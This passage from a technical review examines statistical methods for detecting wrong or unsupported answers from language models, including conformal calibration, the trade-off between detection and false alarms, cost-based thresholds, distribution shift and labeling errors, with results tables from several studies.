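SC-LEC, a fix by Wang, Ye and colleagues, limits how far the search for a threshold can go. It requires two separate sets of marked answers.

1. Use the first set to find a threshold, called the anchor, that is safe with room to spare. With 95% confidence, its expected score in LEC's points is at most −η per question.
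2. Calculate how many calibration answers beyond the anchor the search may include.
3. Use the second set to pick the loosest threshold within that range at which the total is zero or less.

In the less cautious of its two versions, the range is the largest whole number h that satisfies

$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q)$$

where n is the size of the second set and q limits the chance that the anchor fails on it. A new answer has at most an h/(n + 1) chance of falling in the extra range, where it can add at most 1 − α points. The margin at the anchor is large enough to cover this even if every answer in the range is wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, with 2,738 answers in the second set and a 20% target, a typical margin of 0.082 allowed the search to include 279 more answers. The answers released beyond the anchor were wrong 23% of the time, but the error rate for all released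 answers was only 7.8%.

SC-LEC combines both types of guarantee. With 95% confidence over the draw of the first set, the error rate is within the target on average over possible second sets. The error rate at the one threshold a company ends up using may still exceed the target.

The next table compares how much LEC and SC-LEC withheld at a 20% target with the minimum from the formula above.

| Questions and model | Original error rate | Least that must be withheld | Withheld by LEC | Withheld by SC-LEC |
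|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 0% | 0.04% | 22% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 22% | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 24% | 36% | 61% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 43% | 65% | 99.6% |

In the first row, the model already met the target without a detector, but SC-LEC still withheld more than a fifth of its answers, mostly because of the choice of anchor. The main tests used the anchor with the largest margin. When Wang and colleagues used the loosest safe anchor instead, SC-LEC released 99.97% of the answers. On TriviaQA, the margins were much smaller, and SC-LEC released almost no answers from the weaker model, even with nearly 6,000 marked answers.

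Learn-then-test, the general approach behind COIN, released more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also gives a guarantee for the threshold in use, so a developer who needs a proven limit on the error rate currently has little reason to choose SC-LEC.

Guarantees with 95% confidence are limited too, because they describe the procedure before anyone sees the result. A system that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to be safe. The same paper illustrates this. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time, its score is useless, and the target error rate is 20%. A developer marks 20 answers, and by luck all of them are right, so the anchor passes. This happens only about once in 27,000 attempts, so the procedure easily meets its 95% guarantee. But the system releases answers only after such a lucky draw, so 40% of all the answers it ever releases are wrong.

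### When the lowest scores include wrong answers

Even a valid rule releases no answers if those with the lowest scores are wrong too often. Suppose 40% of a model's answers have a semantic entropy of 0, and 12% of those are wrong. A threshold releases either all of them or none, so no threshold that releases any answers can meet a 5% error target, however large the calibration set is.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem in practice. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of biomedical and medical questions. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers shared a semantic entropy of 0. For Ministral-8B on the biomedical questions, filtering by entropy could not reduce the error rate to 15% while still releasing a useful number of answers.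 When they set a threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target. They used the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set, without correcting for chance, but correcting would only have meant withholding more answers.

They then added a linear probe that reads the model's hidden state after the question and predicts whether the answer will be right. A second small classifier combines the probe's output with the entropy score. In the example above, the probe might split the tied answers into a half with 4% errors and a half with 20%, and the system could release the first half.

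Combining the probe with semantic entropy generally improved both the ranking of answers and the trade-off between releasing more answers and making fewer errors. It also brought Ministral's error rates on the biomedical questions much closer to strict targets. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 and semantic entropy's from 0.75 to 0.88, and which did better depended on the model. The probe could help even when semantic entropy was the better detector, because the two scores were only moderately correlated and each caught errors that the other missed.

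The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest of the three sets. There, adding the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. All the tests used short answers. The researchers also trained the second classifier on the same data as the probe, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, propose an adjustment that needs only the text of the answers, not hidden states. It raises the entropy score when the largest group of answers looks fragile, for example because its members are not very similar. In their illustration, a model asked ten times for the capital of Australia answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. The ordinary score is 0.55, just under a threshold of 0.58, so the system would release the wrong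 answer. The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, so the system withholds the answer. But the adjustment only scales up existing entropy, so if all ten answers had been Sydney in the same words, the score would have stayed at 0.

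## What a guaranteed detection rate costs on different tasks

A detector can meet any guarantee on its detection rate by flagging nearly everything. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calibrated several models to find unsupported sentences in medical summaries. With scores from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the detector met its target on both datasets tested only by flagging every sentence. With GPT-5-mini and the same target, it flagged about 14%. The calibration procedure was identical, so the difference came from how well each model's scores separated supported from unsupported sentences.

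### False alarms at a fixed detection rate

Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the average wrong answer scores d standard deviations higher than the average right one. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Catching a share D of the wrong answers costs

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(D)-\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

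At an AUROC of 0.80, the average wrong answer scores d = 1.19 standard deviations above the average right answer. To catch 95% of wrong answers, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the average wrong answer, which is 0.455 below the average right answer. About 68% of right answers score above that threshold and get flagged too.

| AUROC | 80% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
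|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 71% | 82% | 94% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 54% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 30% | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |

Catching the last few wrong answers adds the most false alarms. At an AUROC of 0.90, increasing the detection rate from 80% to 95% raises the false alarm rate from 17% to 43%.

Real scores follow these curves only roughly. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) fitted bell curves to the scores of a hidden-state probe and calculated an AUROC of 0.691, almost exactly the measured 0.693. But a match in AUROC doesn't test the tails of the curves, where a strict threshold falls. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on English questions in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) provide a better check. They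 imply that flagging all but the most confident fifth of answers catches 96% of the wrong ones with a false alarm rate of 68%, whereas the formula predicts a rate of 79%. The estimates in the rest of this section could therefore be off by ten percentage points or more.

### Artificial errors and real ones

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured this tradeoff directly for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it is given. A "hallucination" here is an answer that the documents don't support. The detector averaged three scores: the distance between the answer's embedding and that of the nearest document, how weakly the documents entailed the answer's least supported sentence, and the share of the answer's words that resembled nothing in the documents. Sinha set the threshold using only wrong answers, with the ordinary conformal rule and a target detection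 rate of 95%.

| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The detection rate was close to its target on all four datasets, but the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Wrong answers swapped in from other questions are easy to spot because they use different words and concern a different subject. On Natural Questions, these swapped answers had an average score of 0.49 and the right ones 0.11, with almost no spread in either group. On HaluEval, ChatGPT's wrong answers averaged 0.33 and the right ones 0.30, with a spread of more than 0.1 in each group. Sinha read 30 examples and classed 87% of the HaluEval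 errors as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

On HaluEval, the detector was worse than random flagging. It flagged every right answer and still missed 5% of the wrong ones. Lowering the target detection rate to 80% didn't help, because the detector then caught 81% of wrong answers but still flagged 90% of right ones.

The other two figures are based on few right answers. The RAGTruth test had 65 right answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95% for the false alarm rate. WikiBio had 238 biographies, and 92% of them contained errors, so at most about 19 were error-free.

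### The judge had an easier target

Sinha contrasts these results with a "GPT-4" judge that had a false alarm rate of only 7% on HaluEval. The judge was actually GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, which read the document and the response and replied "faithful" or "hallucination". It was not calibrated, and it caught 67% of the wrong answers rather than 95%.

Sinha acknowledges the mismatch and estimates that the embedding detector would still have a false alarm rate of about 78% if it only had to catch 67%. The judge is clearly the better detector, but this comparison lowers the target for the embeddings. A developer who needs 95% detection would want to know the judge's false alarm rate at that level.

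The judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so there was no threshold to lower. Reaching 95% detection with those verdicts requires flagging a random 85% of the answers it passed, which raises the false alarm rate from 7% to 86%. A developer could instead get a graded score from the judge's token probabilities or from repeated verdicts. If that score followed the bell curves above, 67% detection with 7% false alarms would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91, and catching 95% would produce about 39% false alarms.

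Sinha concludes that methods based on similarity of meaning fail and only reasoning works, but one of the paper's own results weakens this conclusion. A pair of entailment models caught 93% of the HaluEval errors with 57% false alarms. By the same arithmetic, they would have about 19% false alarms at the judge's detection rate, which is worse than the judge's 7% but far better than 78%.

### How the price varies by task

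In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues ran the same detectors on many kinds of task. The table shows results for two of them on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states, and SelfCheckGPT compares repeated answers. The false alarm rates are estimates from the formula at a 95% detection rate.

| Task | SAPLMA: AUROC | False alarms | SelfCheckGPT: AUROC | False alarms |
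|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 0.93 | 32% | 0.66 | 85% |
| School mathematics | 0.83 | 61% | 0.81 | 66% |
| Question answering | 0.81 | 66% | 0.74 | 77% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.78 | 71% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Writing code | 0.71 | 80% | 0.55 | 93% |
| Applying scientific theorems | 0.70 | 82% | 0.53 | 94% |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.68 | 84% | 0.66 | 86% |
| Summarization | 0.67 | 85% | 0.64 | 87% |

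Tool use has by far the lowest false alarm rate of any task for the classifier but only the fourth lowest for SelfCheckGPT, so the rate depends on the match between detector and task. It also depends on the model that wrote the answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested semantic entropy on 200 TriviaQA questions per model and measured an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-3B. At 95% detection, the estimated false alarm rates are 83% for Llama and 46% for Qwen.

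*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) offers the clearest evidence on why summarization is hard. It trains a linear probe on the hidden states of a separate model that reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, so the probe also works on answers from commercial models whose hidden states are private. The paper compares the probe with LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported passages in the text, on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth. The figures are for the largest of the four reader models, with estimated false alarm rates at 95% detection in brackets.

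| Task | LettuceDetect: AUROC | Probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Turning data records into text | 0.897 (44%) | 0.880 (49%) |
| Question answering | 0.855 (56%) | 0.858 (55%) |
| Summarization | 0.746 (76%) | 0.838 (60%) |

When a model turns a restaurant's record into a paragraph, a detector can often find an error by comparing the paragraph with the record word by word. Errors in summaries are harder to find this way because a false summary may use only words from the source but combine them wrongly. The probe's performance drops less on summaries, presumably because hidden states capture more than shared wording. Length doesn't explain the difficulty, since ranking summaries by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.515, about the same as guessing.

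The probes also did much better than the same models' own verdicts. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of the four readers directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, the AUROC was 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the probes. They tried only one prompt, and the readers had at most 14 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the better result for GPT-4o-mini, but it does show that a language model can do poorly as a judge.

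### What the base rate changes

Averaging the scores from the probe and LettuceDetect gave an AUROC of 0.924, which implies a false alarm rate of about 35% at 95% detection. This AUROC pools responses from six models, whose share of responses with errors ranged from 9% to 56%. A detector can improve a pooled AUROC by recognizing which model wrote a response. For example, a detector that gives a low score to everything that reads like GPT-4 will usually be correct, but it will miss GPT-4's errors. The AUROC averaged 0.896 when calculated separately for each model.

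For GPT-4 alone, the AUROC was 0.872, which implies a false alarm rate of about 52% (the share of good responses flagged). Only 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contained an error, so out of 1,000 responses, the detector would flag about 88 of the 93 bad ones and 467 good ones. About one flag in six would be correct. The test included only 42 bad responses from GPT-4, and the confidence interval for the AUROC is consistent with a false alarm rate from 33% to 66%.

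The base rate usually changes because the model or the questions have changed, and the kinds of errors change too. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human labels on 50 samples of financial text. The detector missed 1% of overt errors, 47% of misstated magnitudes and 46% of errors in implied claims. If a better model stopped making overt errors, the same detector would catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors.

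### Medical summaries

*CARE* requires that, on average, at most 15% of summaries contain an unsupported sentence that the detector failed to flag, which is stricter than a detection rate for sentences. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries, GPT-5-mini rated how well the source supported each sentence, and GPT-5's labels were treated as correct. The thresholds below come from one split of the data and apply to one minus the support score, so a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be wrong. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published averages.

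| Summaries of | Unsupported sentences | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 4.4% | 0.30 | 88% | 10% |
| Hospital stays | 6.1% | 0.40 | 86% | 9% |
| Radiology findings | 6.6% | 0.50 | 83% | 20% |
| All notes from an admission | 8.5% | 0.20 | 95% | 16% |
| Research articles | 4.4% | 0.50 | 86% | 4% |

Long summaries need a higher detection rate because each extra error is another chance to miss one. A summary of all the notes from an admission had about 36 sentences, about three of them unsupported. If the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, it catches all three about 86% of the time, which just meets the target. Radiology summaries had only about five sentences, but the scores separated good sentences from bad ones less well, so there were more false alarms even with a lower detection rate.

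These false alarm rates are far lower than the earlier estimates for summarization. The detection rates are also lower, which may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that GPT-5-mini judges one sentence at a time with access to the source. Scores from BERT embeddings met the same target only by flagging 44% to 95% of sentences, depending on the dataset.

GPT-5-mini may also look better than it is because GPT-5 made the labels, and two models from one family can share mistakes. In a small but reassuring check against two clinicians, the calibrated detector flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that either clinician had marked as unsupported. Sentences marked by both were counted twice.

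A detector's default threshold is a poor substitute for calibration. At the default of 0.5, three detectors exceeded the 15% limit in five of seven tests. In one of the two tests that met the limit, an entailment model flagged 58% of radiology sentences, and calibration reduced this to 40%.

Flagging sentences also wastes less work than withholding whole documents. Bedi and colleagues used the same target to calibrate rules that reject entire summaries, and these rules rejected 28% to 84% of the summaries.

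### Medical questions in English and Arabic

Mariya tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions and measured each model's confidence as the gap between its two most probable options. The published error rates imply the following for a system that releases only the fifth of answers with the highest confidence.

| Model and language | AUROC | Wrong before detection | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Released answers that are wrong |
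|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 0.73 | 44% | 96% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 0.65 | 57% | 88% | 70% | 35% |
| Jais, English | 0.60 | 63% | 86% | 70% | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.58 | 69% | 84% | 70% | 54% |

All four systems withhold about 70% of their right answers, but this results in a low error rate only for Qwen2.5 in English. A detection rate of 84% is only four percentage points higher than the 80% expected from withholding four fifths of the answers at random.

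Language may not be the cause of the difference. The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, with different subjects and numbers of options, and Mariya doesn't attribute the gap to language. Even Jais, an Arabic-centric model, did worse in Arabic.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how language affects detection. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector that uses hidden states, scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on HaluEval with Mistral-7B. It did worse in Bangla and worst in Amharic, which is rare in that model's training data. But *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that in Bengali and Urdu, the models' accuracy fell more than the detectors' performance did. The paper's explanation is that models split text in rare languages into a larger number of less familiar tokens, which spreads their probabilities over more options at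 every step, while a classifier trained in the same language only has to choose between "right" and "wrong". By this reasoning, scores based directly on token probabilities should suffer more than trained classifiers, because even right answers would look uncertain.

### Frontier models as judges

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of 900 answers from three small open models. The judges could see a reference answer, which detectors don't have in actual use. One prompt defined a hallucination as anything the reference didn't support. Another included only contradictions and false claims, which was also the standard for the human labels. The rates below come from pooling the published error counts.

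| Judge | Standard in the prompt | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Anything unsupported | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | Only false claims | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anything unsupported | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Only false claims | 86% | 11% |

Under the broader standard, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the right answers, often because they included true details that the short reference answer lacked. Under the narrower standard, neither judge reached 90% detection, even with the reference answer. Some disagreements between the judges and the human labels may be human mistakes, because one annotator supplied all the labels used for scoring, and a second annotator agreed strongly but not perfectly.

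Benchmarks that grade answers against a reference can also penalize a detector for accepting a correct answer that contains more information than the reference.

None of these studies calibrated a detector to catch 95% of the errors in GPT-5.4's or Claude Opus 4.7's own answers. The closest evidence is Pawar and colleagues' test of semantic entropy on GPT-5.4. The best AUROC in that test was 0.62, which implies that catching 95% of errors would mean flagging about 89% of correct answers. *CARE* did work when GPT-5 wrote the summaries. Across the alternative writers tested, 11% to 15% of summaries contained unflagged errors.

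### Choosing a threshold from costs

A 95% target takes no account of what a miss or a false alarm costs. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong. Releasing it costs q times the cost of a miss on average, and flagging it costs 1 − q times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every answer with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being wrong. This assumes that correct flags do no harm. If a person has to check every flagged answer, and a miss is as bad as 20 checks, the cut-off is 1/20 (5%).

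*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the answers with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong. Raw model probabilities can be far off. In Mariya's test, Qwen2.5 gave 69% of its English answers a probability above 99%, and the 1/21 rule would have released all of them, even though about a third were wrong.

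Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probabilities by a single fitted number. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 39 percentage points to 7. The most confident group of answers was still wrong 8% of the time, so the rule would now flag everything. That is the right decision with this score, given how bad misses and false alarms are here. Releasing even the most confident group would make sense only if a miss were less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

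*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested rules for referring tickets to a person, with a wrong label costing five times as much as a referral. A fixed break-even rule referred every ticket in seven tests of prompted language models. For four trained classifiers, thresholds chosen on calibration data reduced the total cost. Choosing thresholds to minimize cost on calibration data doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but the data must contain a realistic share of wrong answers.

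Probabilities calibrated at one base rate of errors are wrong at another. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues gave usable probabilities when 35% of responses had errors, but their default threshold worked badly for the two models with error rates near 10%. If only the base rate has changed, multiplying the odds of an error by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones corrects the probability. For example, a 50% chance of error becomes about 16% when the base rate falls from 35% to 9%.

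Using a detector can be worse than having people review every answer. *DATUM* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, compares the two by adding the work of reviewing to the harm from misses. Suppose the earlier detector, which caught 90% of wrong answers and flagged 20% of right ones, checks 1,000 answers, and each miss is as bad as 20 reviews. If 300 answers are wrong, it flags 410 and misses 30, for a total equivalent to 410 + 600 = 1,010 reviews, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything. If only 50 are wrong, the detector's total is 335.

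In general, a detector saves money only if the error rate among the answers it releases is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. Kotte recommends this ratio as the best target for that error rate, but a system that exactly meets it costs the same as one that releases nothing. The cheapest policy applies the ratio as a limit on each answer's probability of being wrong, which brings the average error rate below the ratio.

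The best detection rate therefore depends on the base rate even when costs and scores stay the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, uses the formula

$$\text{average cost} = (1-\mu)\times\text{false alarm rate} + \mu\lambda\times\text{miss rate}$$

where μ is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. With λ at 20 and the bell curves from before, the cheapest thresholds give these results.

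| Share of answers that are wrong | AUROC 0.80: detection / false alarms | AUROC 0.90: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% / 89% | 98% / 61% |
| 5% | 74% / 29% | 82% / 19% |
| 1% | 23% / 3% | 51% / 4% |

When 1% of answers are wrong and the detector's AUROC is 0.80, requiring it to catch 95% of wrong answers costs more than three times as much as using no detector.

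## When the guarantees no longer hold

These guarantees depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions and on accurate grading of the calibration answers. Even then, a guarantee covers only an average over questions, so the detector can do much worse on some kinds of question than on others.

### New questions that differ from the calibration questions

Changing the prompt can break a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit on the error rate among released answers. With the original prompt, 7.3% of released answers were wrong. At the same threshold, the error rate rose to 20.3% when they asked the model to reason step by step, but only to 7.8% when they used a prompt in formal academic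 language.

The paper attributes this to the higher entropy of the reasoning answers. Higher entropy would explain why the old threshold released fewer answers (67% instead of 87%), but not why more of them were wrong. For that to happen, answers with the same score must have been wrong more often than before.

A guarantee can fail when the topic or the group of users changes. A false alarm limit fails if right answers to the new questions score higher than those in the calibration set, and a guaranteed detection rate fails if wrong answers score lower. A limit on the error rate among released answers can fail for either reason, or because the model gets more of the new questions wrong. In another test, Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, using a second model to judge difficulty. The error rate among released answers was 23.3%,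 more than twice the limit.

A new model version changes the answers and usually their scores, so the old calibration scores come from a different system. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) raises this problem for models that keep training on new subjects, whose conformal guarantees may no longer hold.

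Some changes make a threshold too strict instead. Llama-3.1-8B released 69.5% of its answers to the science questions with a threshold calibrated on those questions, but only 28.8% with one calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder test.

### FactTest's correction

FactTest guarantees a detection rate by calibrating on wrong answers. Its extension for changes in the mix of questions uses a density ratio, which measures how much more common a given kind of wrong answer is in the new setting than in the calibration set.

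Suppose the calibration set has 100 wrong answers about medicine and 100 about law, but 90% of wrong answers in the new setting are about medicine. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for medicine and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for law. The method then uses rejection sampling, keeping each calibration answer with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio. It therefore keeps every answer about medicine and about one in nine answers about law. This leaves about 111 wrong answers, 90% of them about medicine, and the method applies the usual rule to these to set the threshold.

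If the largest ratio is B, the method keeps one answer in B on average. If B is 10, a developer would need about 290 wrong answers to end up with 29, the minimum for a 10% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. If a new kind of question is missing from the calibration set, the ratio is infinite and the method can't be used.

The guarantee requires the true ratio and assumes that the same answer to the same question is as likely to be right as before. That assumption fails for questions whose answers change over time, such as who the current prime minister is. The correction also doesn't cover a new model version unless the developer uses that version to recompute the calibration answers and scores.

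Nie and colleagues tested the correction on ParaRel. They calibrated on questions from 15 subject areas and tested on about 12,000 questions from 16 others. To estimate the ratios, they took 1,000 more questions from the new areas and marked the model's answers. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the words in a wrongly answered question, whether it came from the calibration areas or the new ones. They report that the miss rate stayed within its limit.

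This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The two sets of subject areas don't overlap, so the true ratio is probably infinite for many questions, and the researchers capped the estimated ratios at their 90th percentile. The test also used more information than a developer would normally have. If the models were wrong as often on the new questions as on the old ones, about 600 of the 1,000 marked answers were wrong, which is plenty to set a new threshold directly.

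In principle, an unmarked sample of new questions and answers is enough to estimate the ratio if each answer is as likely to be right as before. The ratio for wrong answers is then proportional to the ratio for all answers, and rejection sampling depends only on relative sizes.

### Giving similar questions more weight

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, keep all the calibration questions but give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Their method needs a batch of new questions, but not their answers. They turn every question into an embedding, train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones, and convert its output into a weight for each calibration question.

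They use the weights to build prediction sets, which are lists of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. The same idea could be applied to a wrong-answer detector by weighting the conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{w_{\max} + \text{total weight of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{w_{\max} + \text{total weight of all calibration scores}}$$

where w_max is the largest weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If a few questions carry nearly all the weight, the detector may be unable to flag anything, just as with a very small calibration set.

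Lin and colleagues tested the prediction sets on 16 open models, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for all 272 combinations. The ordinary method fell below 90% on some combinations for every model, and on more than half of them for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model and made low results rarer, but it did not eliminate them and generally produced larger sets.

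Their theorem guarantees 90% minus a gap, which depends on how much the score distribution of heavily weighted calibration questions differs from that of the new questions. Measuring the gap would require answers to the new questions. They argue that the gap is small by assuming that questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but this assumption could easily fail. For example, "Who won the 2018 World Cup?" and "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" are almost the same sentence, but a model trained in 2025 could have learned only the first answer.

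Other methods address changes that are harder to describe in advance. *CoFact* re-estimates the density ratio as the questions change, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles a new mix of groups without needing labels for each question's group.

### A good average with a weak group

A detector can meet a 90% target while missing half the errors in a small group.

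| | Wrong answers | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most questions | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Small group | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| **All questions** | **1,000** | **900** | **90%** |

The small group could be questions about popular misconceptions. The 90% guarantee remains valid, but it is of little use to someone who asks mainly these questions. If the group grows to half of all wrong answers, the overall detection rate drops to 72%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

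The simplest fix is to calibrate each group separately, but this takes much more data. With ten groups, FactTest's rule needs at least 51 wrong answers per group to be 95% confident that all ten miss rates are at most 10%. If the model gets 5% of questions wrong, someone has to mark about 10,000 answers in total.

Salem and colleagues propose a compromise for limiting the error rate among released answers. They arrange groups of questions in a tree, with all questions at the top and smaller groups at each level below.

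1. Start with the smallest groups. For each, find the loosest threshold at which the upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the limit.
2. Remove the calibration answers that these thresholds would release, and calibrate the next larger group on the rest. The remaining questions are usually harder.
3. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest group first. If the answer doesn't pass, try the next larger group, and withhold the answer if it passes none.

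To be 95% confident about every group at once, the method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups. It ignores groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, but a group needs more than 30 to have its own threshold. With five groups and a 10% limit, a threshold has to release at least 44 calibration answers, even if all of them are right. With 200 groups, the minimum is 79.

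In their main test, Salem and colleagues divided science questions into three equal groups (easy, medium and hard) by the model's own confidence. They calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of questions from each group, then tested it on a set that was half hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, though most of Qwen's breaches were probably small, since its average error rate was 9.9%. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence might have exaggerated the problem, so they repeated the test using another model to rate difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, while separate thresholds for each group failed in 2%.

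The tree adds a guarantee for all groups at once, but it requires a lot of resources. This table shows results when the mix of questions didn't change.

| Model | One threshold: answers released | Error rate | Tree: answers released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

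Qwen got only 12.6% of the questions wrong, so a perfect detector could have met the limit by withholding 3% of Qwen's answers, but the tree withheld 52%. About 11 percentage points of the tree's extra withholding came from dividing the 5% among the groups, and most of the rest came from calibrating on the harder leftover questions.

Much of the protection also comes from withholding more answers rather than from the grouping. Under the ordinary single threshold, the worst-off difficulty group exceeded the 10% limit in 70% to 96% of trials. But when Salem and colleagues made the single threshold strict enough to release as few answers as the tree, it protected the groups about as well as the tree did in five of six comparisons. The tree still has an advantage because it finds a safe level of strictness automatically, whereas the single threshold had to be set to match the tree's level. Neither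 method ensures equal service across groups, because a group with more errors will have more of its answers withheld.

### Wrong marks in the calibration set

A limit on wrong answers applies only to answers that are marked wrong, and some wrong answers may be marked correct. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of such marking errors for models that turn questions into database queries. They set a threshold meant to release wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. To mark the answers, they used the benchmark's usual check, which runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. Two queries that mean different things can return the same result by chance, so a wrong query can pass this check.

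A stricter check requires the two queries to agree on dozens of databases. With the threshold unchanged, this check raised the measured share of released wrong answers by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points across four models. Two database experts then judged every distinct answer from two of the models without seeing either check's result.

| Model | One database | Many databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
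| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

By the experts' judgment, the true share was about twice what the usual check reported. The stricter check underestimated it for one model and overestimated it for the other. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, and 15% to 18% of those it accepted.

Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" in lower case and returns nothing, while the model's query returns the number.

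Checking for word overlap with a reference answer can also label wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. Nie and colleagues mark an answer right if the reference appears in its first few tokens. The answer "Sydney, not Canberra" would count as right if the reference is "Canberra", and "JFK" would count as wrong if the reference is "John F. Kennedy". How these errors affect the guarantee depends on which error rate it limits.

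| Guarantee | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm limit | Can fail if these answers score higher than other right answers | Usually holds, but the detector catches fewer wrong answers |
| Minimum detection rate | Usually holds, but the detector withholds more right answers | Can fail if these answers score lower than other wrong answers |
| Limit on released errors | Holds, but the detector withholds more answers | Can fail, because some released errors go uncounted |

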